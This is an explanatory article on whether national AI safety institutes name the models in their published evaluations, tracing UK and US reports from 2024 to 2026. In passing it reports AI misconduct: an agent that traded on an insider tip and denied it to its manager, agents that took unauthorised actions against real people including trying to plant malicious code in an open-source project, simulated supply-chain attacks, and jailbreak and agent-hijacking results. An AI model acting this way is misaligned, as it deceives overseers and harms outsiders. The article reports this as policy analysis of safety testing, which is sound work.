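# Naming AI models in the published evaluations of national AI safety institutes

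## What the institutes test and how a result can be made public

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Britain founded the first in November 2023, at the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. A year later, ten such bodies belonged to an international network, according to *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, the British institute's director and chief technology officer. "AI safety institute" is still the general term, though some institutes have changed their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one was for a time the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

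After testing a model, an institute must decide what to publish and whether to name the model. Buyers can do little with a score if they don't know which model it belongs to. But the developer may have voluntarily shared the model before release, and may not want it named.

### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists four areas for the institute to examine: abilities that help people do harm (cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons), effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of safeguards, and anything that might let a system escape human control, such as skill at deceiving its operators.

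The simplest method is a set of questions. The AI Safety Institute (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. A newer set, DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale used it to test roughly 30 frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They were generally about 50% accurate and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

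Other methods take more labour. In red-teaming, experts spend time trying to break a model's safeguards. When the British institute did this with the firm Faculty AI, basic prompting techniques broke the safeguards immediately. Human uplift studies measure how much further people get on a harmful task with the model than with existing tools such as web search. Agent evaluations give the model a goal and some tools and record what it does. For the Bletchley summit, Apollo Research, a testing group, put a model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio and gave it an illegal insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and often denied having had one when its manager asked.

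A result can be a percentage, a description of how a safeguard failed, or a record of bad conduct in a simulation. Some of these are safer to publish than others, because a working method for getting past a safeguard would help an attacker considerably, while a percentage would help little.

Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute never endorses the safety of a particular model. In its 2024 statement, the institute described its tests as preliminary and not comprehensive. It also said that it lacked the capacity to test every released model and chose which to test by estimated risk, based on factors such as the computing power used in training. Readers therefore can't conclude much from a model's absence from the published results, since the institute may have withheld what it found or may never have tested the model.

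### Why an institute has to ask

The British institute is not a regulator, and its founding paper gave it no responsibility for release decisions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it also cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung reported a government plan to put the institute on a statutory footing. In 2026 *Guardrails for growth*, by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of any power to halt a deployment among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, to hold enforcement powers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security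 Bill*. The problem is harder because American and Chinese firms develop most of the advanced models and British law does not easily reach them.

An amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government tabled in October 2026, may change part of this. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and require tests of their models. It could apply, for example, where an energy company uses a model and the developer is classed as a critical supplier. Telecompaper reports in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* that secondary legislation and consultation with industry are to follow, so the scope of the power is not yet settled. A power to inspect would also not necessarily include a power to publish the results.

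The American arrangements are voluntary too. The White House finalised their current terms, a framework for testing frontier models, in August 2026 but did not release the text, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the following month. The European Union is the main exception. Providers of general-purpose models there have had legal duties since August 2025, including producing technical documentation and publishing a summary of their training content, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

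### Three routes to a model

A pre-deployment test needs the developer's permission, because nobody else has the model yet. The developer can refuse, and its own government can press it to refuse. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not give the British institute its Mythos 5.1 model before launch in September 2026, while OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access was restored after 17 days. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that ministers never confirmed a general loss of access.

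Once a model is on sale, an institute can pay to use it through the public interface, as any customer does. The institute needs no special agreement, but the developer's ordinary terms of use apply, and the developer could in principle close the account. Ilott and Leung describe regular tests of publicly available models in addition to the tests that developers arrange.

**Downloaded weights.** The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. An institute that has downloaded the weights needs no further help from the developer, who cannot take the copy back. This is convenient for testing, but the Commons committee worries that it also makes such models hard to control after release.

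Institutes can test a great many models without special permission, but only after the public already has them. The founding paper presented evaluations as an early warning system, so the institutes badly want access before release, which developers control.

### Six forms of disclosure

Suppose an institute gives three invented models, Alder, Birch and Cedar, the same 100 cyber-attack tasks. Alder solves 62, Birch 35 and Cedar 20. The table lists the ways the public might learn of these results, roughly from least to most revealing.

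| Form | What the public sees | What the form removes |
|---|---|---|
| Kept within government | Nothing | Scores, names and the fact of the test |
| List of models tested | Alder, Birch, Cedar | Every score |
| Aggregate reporting | Three models solved 39 tasks on average | The names and the spread |
| Anonymised labels | Model A: 62; Model B: 35; Model C: 20 | The names |
| Developer's system card | Alder's card: 62 tasks. Birch's card: "an institute tested this model". Cedar's card: no mention | Whatever each developer leaves out |
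| Named report | Alder: 62; Birch: 35; Cedar: 20 | Neither names nor scores, though the institute may hold back the tasks and methods |

The order is only rough, because whether a list of names without scores tells more than scores under anonymised labels depends on what the reader wants to know. Neither helps somebody choosing between Alder and Birch. Somebody who wants to know how fast cyber skills are improving can use the anonymised scores, and perhaps averages, although an average of 39 describes none of these three models and would be the same if all of them had solved 39.

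When a government doesn't publish its test results, the developer normally still learns what the testers found, but the public does not. Under the British founding paper, the institute could also share results with other countries where the models would be used. In the United States, for example, CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* of November 2026, and members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on particular systems had stopped.

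In October 2026, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name all the other models under test. FedScoop reported aggregate figures for DualChem, giving a general level of accuracy and a top level for about 30 models.

A system card is a developer's report of its own and others' tests of a model it is releasing. It attaches the model's real name to the institute's finding, which labels never do, but the developer decides what to include and how to word it. A reader of Cedar's card in the table cannot tell whether an institute tested Cedar at all. In a named report, the institute publishes under its own authority and can compare the three models. The British institute has used both labels and named reports at different times.

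### Permission to test, to publish and to name

"Voluntary" is ambiguous here because a developer can agree to three separate things: letting the institute test the model, letting it publish the result, and letting it use the model's real name in the published result. For a model that is not yet on the market, all three may be terms of the access agreement, the voluntary arrangement under which the developer gives the institute access to the model.

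A developer can agree to a test without agreeing to publication, and to publication without agreeing to have its model named. For example, if Alder's developer agrees to all three, Birch's agrees to publication under a label, and Cedar's agrees only to the test, the institute publishes "Alder: 62; Model B: 35", and readers do not learn that a third model was tested. South Korea's rule of June 2026 similarly separates publication from naming. Disclosure goes ahead unless the company refuses, and the institute withholds some names on request.

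When an institute has bought its access or downloaded the weights, there is no access agreement, and so no confidentiality clause of that kind to give the developer a veto. The institute is then restrained only by its own judgment about security and accuracy and by its wish to see the company's next model early. That wish can weigh heavily, but it is still a matter of policy, and an institute that says it "cannot" name a model it downloaded would need to explain what prevents it.

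### The first official reasons

A 2023 paper from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave reasons for an institute to publish its results and reasons to hold back. It gave governments a key role in "providing publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems". Most testing of the leading systems took place inside the companies that built them, with no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. A government could test without commercial pressure, and it had the secret knowledge that national security tests require.

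An institute might count as "publicly accountable" without publishing any scores, if a minister answers to Parliament for it. The department promised to share findings "appropriately" with policymakers, regulators, companies, international partners and the public. It also suggested that the institute could act as a trusted intermediary for information that firms don't share with one another because of competition law and concerns about intellectual property. That role requires discretion, which is in tension with informing the public.

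In a more guarded statement in February 2024, the institute said it hoped to publish "a select portion" of its findings. It placed restrictions on anything proprietary, sensitive or related to national security, and kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. By November 2024 it had evaluated 16 models, and Ilott and Leung wrote that it could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material.

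The restriction on proprietary information protects the developer, the one on national security protects the state, and "sensitive" could cover almost anything. The name of a model already on sale does not obviously fall under any of these restrictions, though the name of an unannounced model might well be proprietary. The institute's wording on publication did not promise names, and it did not list a developer's objection among the grounds for leaving them out. Yet the same statement left the models unnamed in several of its results. It attributed the microbiology scores to "a set of LLMs" and called the model whose safeguards gave way to basic prompting "the LLM". It also reported that an unnamed model's career advice for a teenager interested in French and History was to become a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less affluent.

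## The United Kingdom: from colour labels to named reports

The British institute, which has used the abbreviation AISI under both of its names, published its first technical post on 20 May 2024. The post gave results for five publicly available language models under the labels Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow (AISI, 2024). By November 2024 the institute was reporting on a model by name. Its December 2025 summary of two years of testing left names out again, but from April 2026 it published a series of reports that named the models, some of them on unflattering behaviour.

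### Five models in colours

For cyber-attacks, AISI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden string of text. It set 83 public challenges aimed at high-school students and 12 aimed at university students. The most capable models solved more than half of the school challenges. They could sometimes reverse-engineer a file in the university challenges, but they made no progress on the other kinds of problem. AISI also wrote 10 private challenges, which could not have leaked into the training data, and the models did about as well on those.

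In chemistry and biology, the models answered more than 600 private questions. Most did about as well as human experts who had web search and up to an hour per question. Yellow gave incomplete answers more often, Green was slightly weaker, and Purple beat the experts on advanced biology questions that asked for new experimental approaches.

AISI also tested whether models could carry out software tasks as agents, without human oversight. Purple and Blue completed between 20% and 40% of the tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour, and Green completed less than 10%. No model completed any of the long tasks, which could take a human four to twenty hours.

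The models did worst on safeguards. AISI asked every model except Yellow harmful questions, first plainly and then with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). Most models rarely complied when asked plainly, though Green complied with up to 28% of one private set of questions. With jailbreaks, all four complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. The jailbreaks were basic, and they did not make answers to a matching set of harmless questions much less accurate.

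Each colour stood for the same model throughout, so a reader could work out that Green was both the weakest agent and the most likely to answer harmful questions. But a company that had built its products on Green could not know that this was the model it used.

AISI did not explain the colour labels, except to note in brackets that "models are anonymised". All five models were already in public use and the jailbreaks relied only on standard queries, so the usual worry about unreleased products can't explain the labels. AISI may have been thinking of its other dealings with the same companies. According to its list of posts, it had announced in February 2024 that it was testing models before release, which required the companies' cooperation.

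AISI gave each developer the detailed findings for its own model so that the developer could improve the model's safety. Research directors and government experts reviewed the post internally, and AISI was setting up an outside panel to review future publications. AISI did not mention developers as reviewers.

### The joint reports with the Americans

The first model that the institute assessed in a named report was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. British and American testers had access to it for a limited period before the release. Anthropic disclosed the test in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* before the institutes published their results on 19 November. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that the two institutes had never before shared results from parallel pre-release tests of a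 model.

The institutes ran separate tests and published the results side by side. The British part included 47 cyber challenges, 32 of them private. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the new model solved 36% of the challenges at "apprentice" level, against 29% for the best comparison model. It succeeded on 66% of the British software engineering tasks, against 64% for the best comparison model, and on 47% of the general reasoning tasks, against 35%. British testers found they could routinely get around the model's safeguards, and American testers got past them in most cases with jailbreaks that were already public.

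This last finding resembles the one AISI had published in May about four of the colour-labelled models, but this time the institutes named Anthropic. They softened the finding by adding that it was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems.

The institutes also named the comparison models, which were the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, all already on the market. Six months after hiding the identity of five public models, AISI was naming public models from a company that was not the subject of the report. In the technical version, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to rely on these comparisons, because the testers had tuned their software mainly for the two Claude models, which could put the others at a disadvantage, and had not allowed for differences in cost. They also wrote that nothing in the report indicated whether a model was safe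 or fit for release.

The British institute also tested the model's abilities in biology but stated that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", and it gave no reason. The American institute published its biology results, which came from a public set of multiple-choice questions. The British institute may have withheld its results for security reasons, since naming the model was clearly not the obstacle.

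The two institutes published their second joint report on 18 December 2024. It covered a version of OpenAI's o1 that OpenAI had released on 5 December. The institutes again had access before the release. OpenAI had already said in its o1 system card that they had tested a version of the model, and that the card did not include those evaluations.

The British results did not show o1 to be a great advance. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. By that measure, o1 solved 79% of the easiest group of British cyber challenges, while the best comparison model solved 90%. At apprentice level, both solved 46%. In the American tests, which used 40 public challenges, o1 led by 45% to 35%.

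The institutes named the model, though OpenAI could fairly have complained that they had tested an early version. That version had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, and it lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. The institutes disclosed these limitations near the start of the report and made no claims about other versions.

The scores in the two reports are not directly comparable. The best apprentice-level score in November was 36%, but a comparison model reached 46% in December, even though all four of December's comparison models had already appeared in the November report. The difference is probably due to a change in method or in which models the British testers ran.

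### More than 30 systems and no names

AISI continued to name some models in 2025. In late November it published a post on whether models behave as their developers intend, and AISI's summary names Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Three weeks later it published the large report, which does not name models.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of research on more than 30 systems. Developers gave AISI access to the models through APIs, in some cases before release or with different safeguards from the public version. AISI wrote that it wanted to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers", and confirmed in an appendix that it did not label models or companies.

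Most of the findings make sense without model names. The best models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about 50% of the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete any expert-level task. The length of cyber task that models could finish unaided, measured by how long an expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. Success rates on tasks related to self-replication, in which a model tries to obtain computing power or copy itself elsewhere, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. A minister deciding how quickly to prepare can use all of these figures without knowing which models were tested.

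When AISI tested safeguards, it found universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work across many kinds of harmful request, for every system. For biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public attack on one system, while another system, which came out six months later and which AISI called "Model B", took an expert more than 7 hours and required a new attack.

AISI wrote that the differences usually came from how much effort a company had put into its defences and which systems it had chosen to give the best ones. It did not attribute them to chance or to the models' general ability. Readers can't tell which companies this finding concerns. AISI named OpenAI and Anthropic as the makers of two techniques that had helped to improve safeguards, but it didn't name the providers whose recent systems gave way to basic and widely available jailbreaks.

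AISI said it withheld details of its riskiest tests to prevent misuse. Its only explanation for leaving out the names was the statement of purpose. That justifies the omission reasonably well for a graph of progress over time, which needs no names. It justifies it less well for the safeguard results, because setting the 10-minute system beside the 7-hour one already compares two specific models.

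### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its own cyber results for the model the same month. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

The post also gave results from "The Last Ones", a cyber range, which is a simulated network that a model has to attack in many connected steps. The range has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so it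 was not really tested on the industrial part.

AISI limited its conclusions because the ranges had no active defenders and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The results showed that Mythos Preview could attack small and weakly defended networks once it had gained access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

The charts also named many other models, going back to GPT-3.5 Turbo and including several from OpenAI. Only four months earlier, the *Trends Report* had covered much the same period and the same four levels of cyber difficulty without naming the model behind any score. AISI gave no reason for the change. The developers of the older models may have agreed to naming in the meantime, or they may never have had a say. AISI ended with practical advice to organisations on security updates, access controls and logging, and a warning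 that named a model that had just made the news was perhaps more likely to get their attention than an anonymous one.

A report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed between 28 April and 5 May. AISI described the model as one of the strongest it had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish.

AISI soon had to revise its published results for Mythos Preview because it had received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the new checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier one, and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

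The name "Mythos Preview" was accurate in both April and May, but readers also needed to know the version and the date. The April finding that it could not complete "Cooling Tower" no longer held in May. With only ten attempts, the gap between 3 and 6 deserves some caution.

The same post shows how naming models can help readers interpret a trend. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. Because AISI named them, readers could see that the possible new acceleration rested on two models from two companies. AISI wrote that it could not yet tell whether they marked a new trend or an isolated jump.

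### Open-weight models in July

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* named two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and reported that they performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. This was AISI's first public measurement of the gap for cyber skills, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The *Trends Report* had given a general figure of 4 to 8 months, based on other organisations' data.

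Later that month AISI published an assessment of Kimi K3, another open-weight model, that it had carried out with its American counterpart. According to AISI's summary, Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

Naming is easiest to justify for downloadable models, which the institute can run without the developer's help. Security teams also want to know which of these models an attacker might be using. But in May 2024 AISI used colour labels for all five models, even though they were also publicly available. Public availability makes naming possible, but AISI has not treated it as a sufficient reason to name a model.

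### Unsanctioned actions in August and September

The August report described an incident in AISI's own testing. From 25 to 28 July, during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The *Incident Report* explained that AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off.

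The report named the models. AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 2. The most serious case was an attempt to get malicious code into a real open-source project. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knew, did no real-world harm.

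These totals don't give each model's rate of bad behaviour unless the number of runs per model is also known. The test conditions also matter. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, pointed out that neither model was on sale in the configuration AISI had tested. A customer who read that Mythos 5 had done this could easily have thought the commercial product did it.

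Here AISI did give a reason for going public. It called the episode "a serious security incident that warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action", as quoted by Out-Law News, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. The incident partly concerned AISI's own conduct, and it would have been awkward to admit that agents had acted against outsiders and then refuse to tell those outsiders whose agents they were. But AISI's reason for disclosing an incident doesn't obviously apply to an ordinary test score, where no outsider has been affected.

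On 28 September AISI published a finding about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and this time the conduct took place only in simulations. AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. (An attack of this kind tampers with software that other people's programs depend on.)

OpenAI had let the institute test Astra, and the institute still published an unfavourable result under the model's real name, with the title "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations".

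AISI returned to the summer's incident on 23 October with an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. On 26 October it published two posts on biology, one about filtering the training data of open-weight protein models and the other about whether leading coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. AISI's summaries of these posts do not name any models.

### What developers could review or refuse

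It is fairly clear what AISI told developers, but much less clear what they could stop it from publishing. Each developer in the May 2024 tests received the findings on its own model. Anthropic and OpenAI received initial findings from the joint tests before releasing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, respectively. There was a good safety reason to share these, since a developer can fix a weakness only if it knows about it. But a company that receives findings may not have seen a draft of the report, and one that sees a draft may have no right to change it.

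The introductions to the two joint reports mention no such right. US AISI and UK AISI did refer to "their agreements with leading AI companies", but only as the basis for more testing after release. In the Mythos Preview post, AISI did not mention any review or consent by Anthropic. None of this rules out a private arrangement. An access agreement could require the developer's consent, let the developer comment on a draft, or leave the decision entirely to the institute, and the published report might look the same in all three cases.

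The content of the reports is some evidence against a broad veto. Developers presumably disliked the findings that testers could routinely get around Claude's safeguards and that o1 did worse than an older model on the easiest cyber challenges. The findings of August and September 2026 were much worse than either. Still, a company might agree to unwelcome publicity to look cooperative, or because it expected the facts to come out anyway.

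AISI did not explain its choice in the colour-label post, the *Trends Report* or the Mythos Preview post. It may name a model when the report is mainly about that model and omit names when it surveys many, which would fit most of the record. However, the single-model reports also name the models they use for comparison, and the July report compared several open-weight and closed models. Growing openness would not alone explain the record, because AISI named Claude and o1 a year before it published the *Trends Report* without names.

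Developer consent is a more promising explanation, though unproven. One company's agreement to a report on one model is much easier to get than every company's agreement to a survey of more than 30 systems, and a single refusal might lead AISI to anonymise the whole survey. AISI would not need agreement for the models used for comparison if it had tested them as an ordinary customer. The publication clauses in the access agreements would show whether this explanation is right.

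The shift to naming models has also been narrower than it looks. Every 2026 title on AISI's blog that names a model relates to cyber-attacks. In chemistry and biology, where AISI withheld its findings on Claude in 2024, the *Trends Report* showed models overtaking human experts but did not name those models.

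## The United States: named reports on Chinese models, little on American ones

The US AI Safety Institute wrote the joint reports of 2024 with its British counterpart. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and kept testing frontier models much as before, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But its published reports changed a good deal. Between September 2025 and July 2026 it published at least five assessments of named models, and all five were about Chinese models.

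CAISI publishes evaluations of frontier models from China under a directive in America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's main AI policy document, as CAISI explained when it announced the first of them. Under the plan, CAISI is also supposed to assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign ones, the state of international competition, and any security flaws or foreign influence that come with using an adversary's AI. By CAISI's account, the instruction to publish applies only to the Chinese models, so it could do the rest of this work without making any of it public.

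### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

The first report appeared on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), including some that were public and others that CAISI had built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

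The best American model solved over 20% more cyber and software engineering tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best. CAISI also tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

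CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. A Chinese model was always likely to do worse on this test, and CAISI's key findings include no matching test of American official narratives. According to MeriTalk, CAISI called the report's results preliminary and acknowledged that its measurements had methodological limitations.

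In December CAISI followed with a shorter report on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 6 November. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi scored 40.0, against 73.5 for GPT-5 and 46.9 for Opus 4. On one mathematics test, however, it scored 93.1, higher than both. CAISI listed the American models by their real names in the same table as Kimi.

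The report also included a censorship test in four languages. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, 7% when they were in English, and even less in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded the set of questions since September and warned readers not to compare these scores directly with those in the DeepSeek report.

### Eight months behind

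CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI gave the model nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the scores, it adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

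p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability exactly matches a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, with equal weight for each of the five fields, and put the capabilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success.

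DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten. The headline figure comes from the age of GPT-5, which was about eight months old and was the closest American match for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

DeepSeek's own data suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI traced much of the difference to the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's model looked roughly equal to the American ones on the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, but it fell behind on others. One of these was PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI stated that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not picked them for their results, but outsiders can't rerun a private test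 like PortBench.

CAISI also disclosed weak points in its evaluation. It had estimated DeepSeek's score on one cyber benchmark from a subset of the tasks, and its results on a popular software engineering benchmark tended to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in set-up. CAISI found that DeepSeek's model cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that met its criteria for a fair comparison. In September, CAISI had listed cost among DeepSeek's shortcomings.

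The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. CAISI's chart showed the gap between the two countries widening, but the article pointed to an index by the company Artificial Analysis in which it had stayed roughly constant. Indexes made in good faith can differ on this if they weight different tasks, but a reader who already suspects CAISI's motives has little reason to prefer its index.

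### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In July CAISI published a 21-page report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service. It reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and similar in cyber capability to Anthropic's four-month-old Opus 4.6. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

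| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on known software flaws) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

For these tests, the three American models ran without their system-level safeguards, the protective filters that a developer adds around a model. The public can't use them in that form. CAISI has therefore published scores, under its own name, for non-public versions of American models, but only as comparisons in a report on another developer's models. CAISI does not mention whether Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to this use of the results, though the companies presumably had to supply these versions.

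CAISI's findings on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most plainly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against it, a sharp contrast with the previous year's DeepSeek models. CAISI cautioned that tests relying on prompts alone understate how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals. It also warned that Z.ai's own service might give different results.

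A joint report with the British institute on Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. On "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares these figures with an average of 28.5 steps for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which the written findings do not name. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, the most serious outcome was the model running code of its own choosing on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

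The two institutes called the assessment preliminary. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and their estimate of its overall cyber capability was based on a single benchmark.

### The tests of American models

Far less is public about CAISI's work with American developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the institute in August 2024, before it was renamed, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before release.

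By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also supplied versions with weaker safeguards, as the GLM-5.2 tests would have required. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) adds that the testing would take place in classified environments. Classified testing may be sensible for a model that can help with weapons or cyber-attacks, but it makes full publication less likely.

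Within a week, even the announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), and the department did not immediately explain why. People who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* said White House officials had told CAISI to take the page down while they finished an executive order on AI (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, republished by Hindustan Times).

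Trump signed that order on 2 June. It asks companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before they release them to other partners. According to the Hindustan Times article, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, soon told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the order into effect. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both Chinese models, still came out in July. The instruction may have had an exception, or somebody may have approved these two reports individually.

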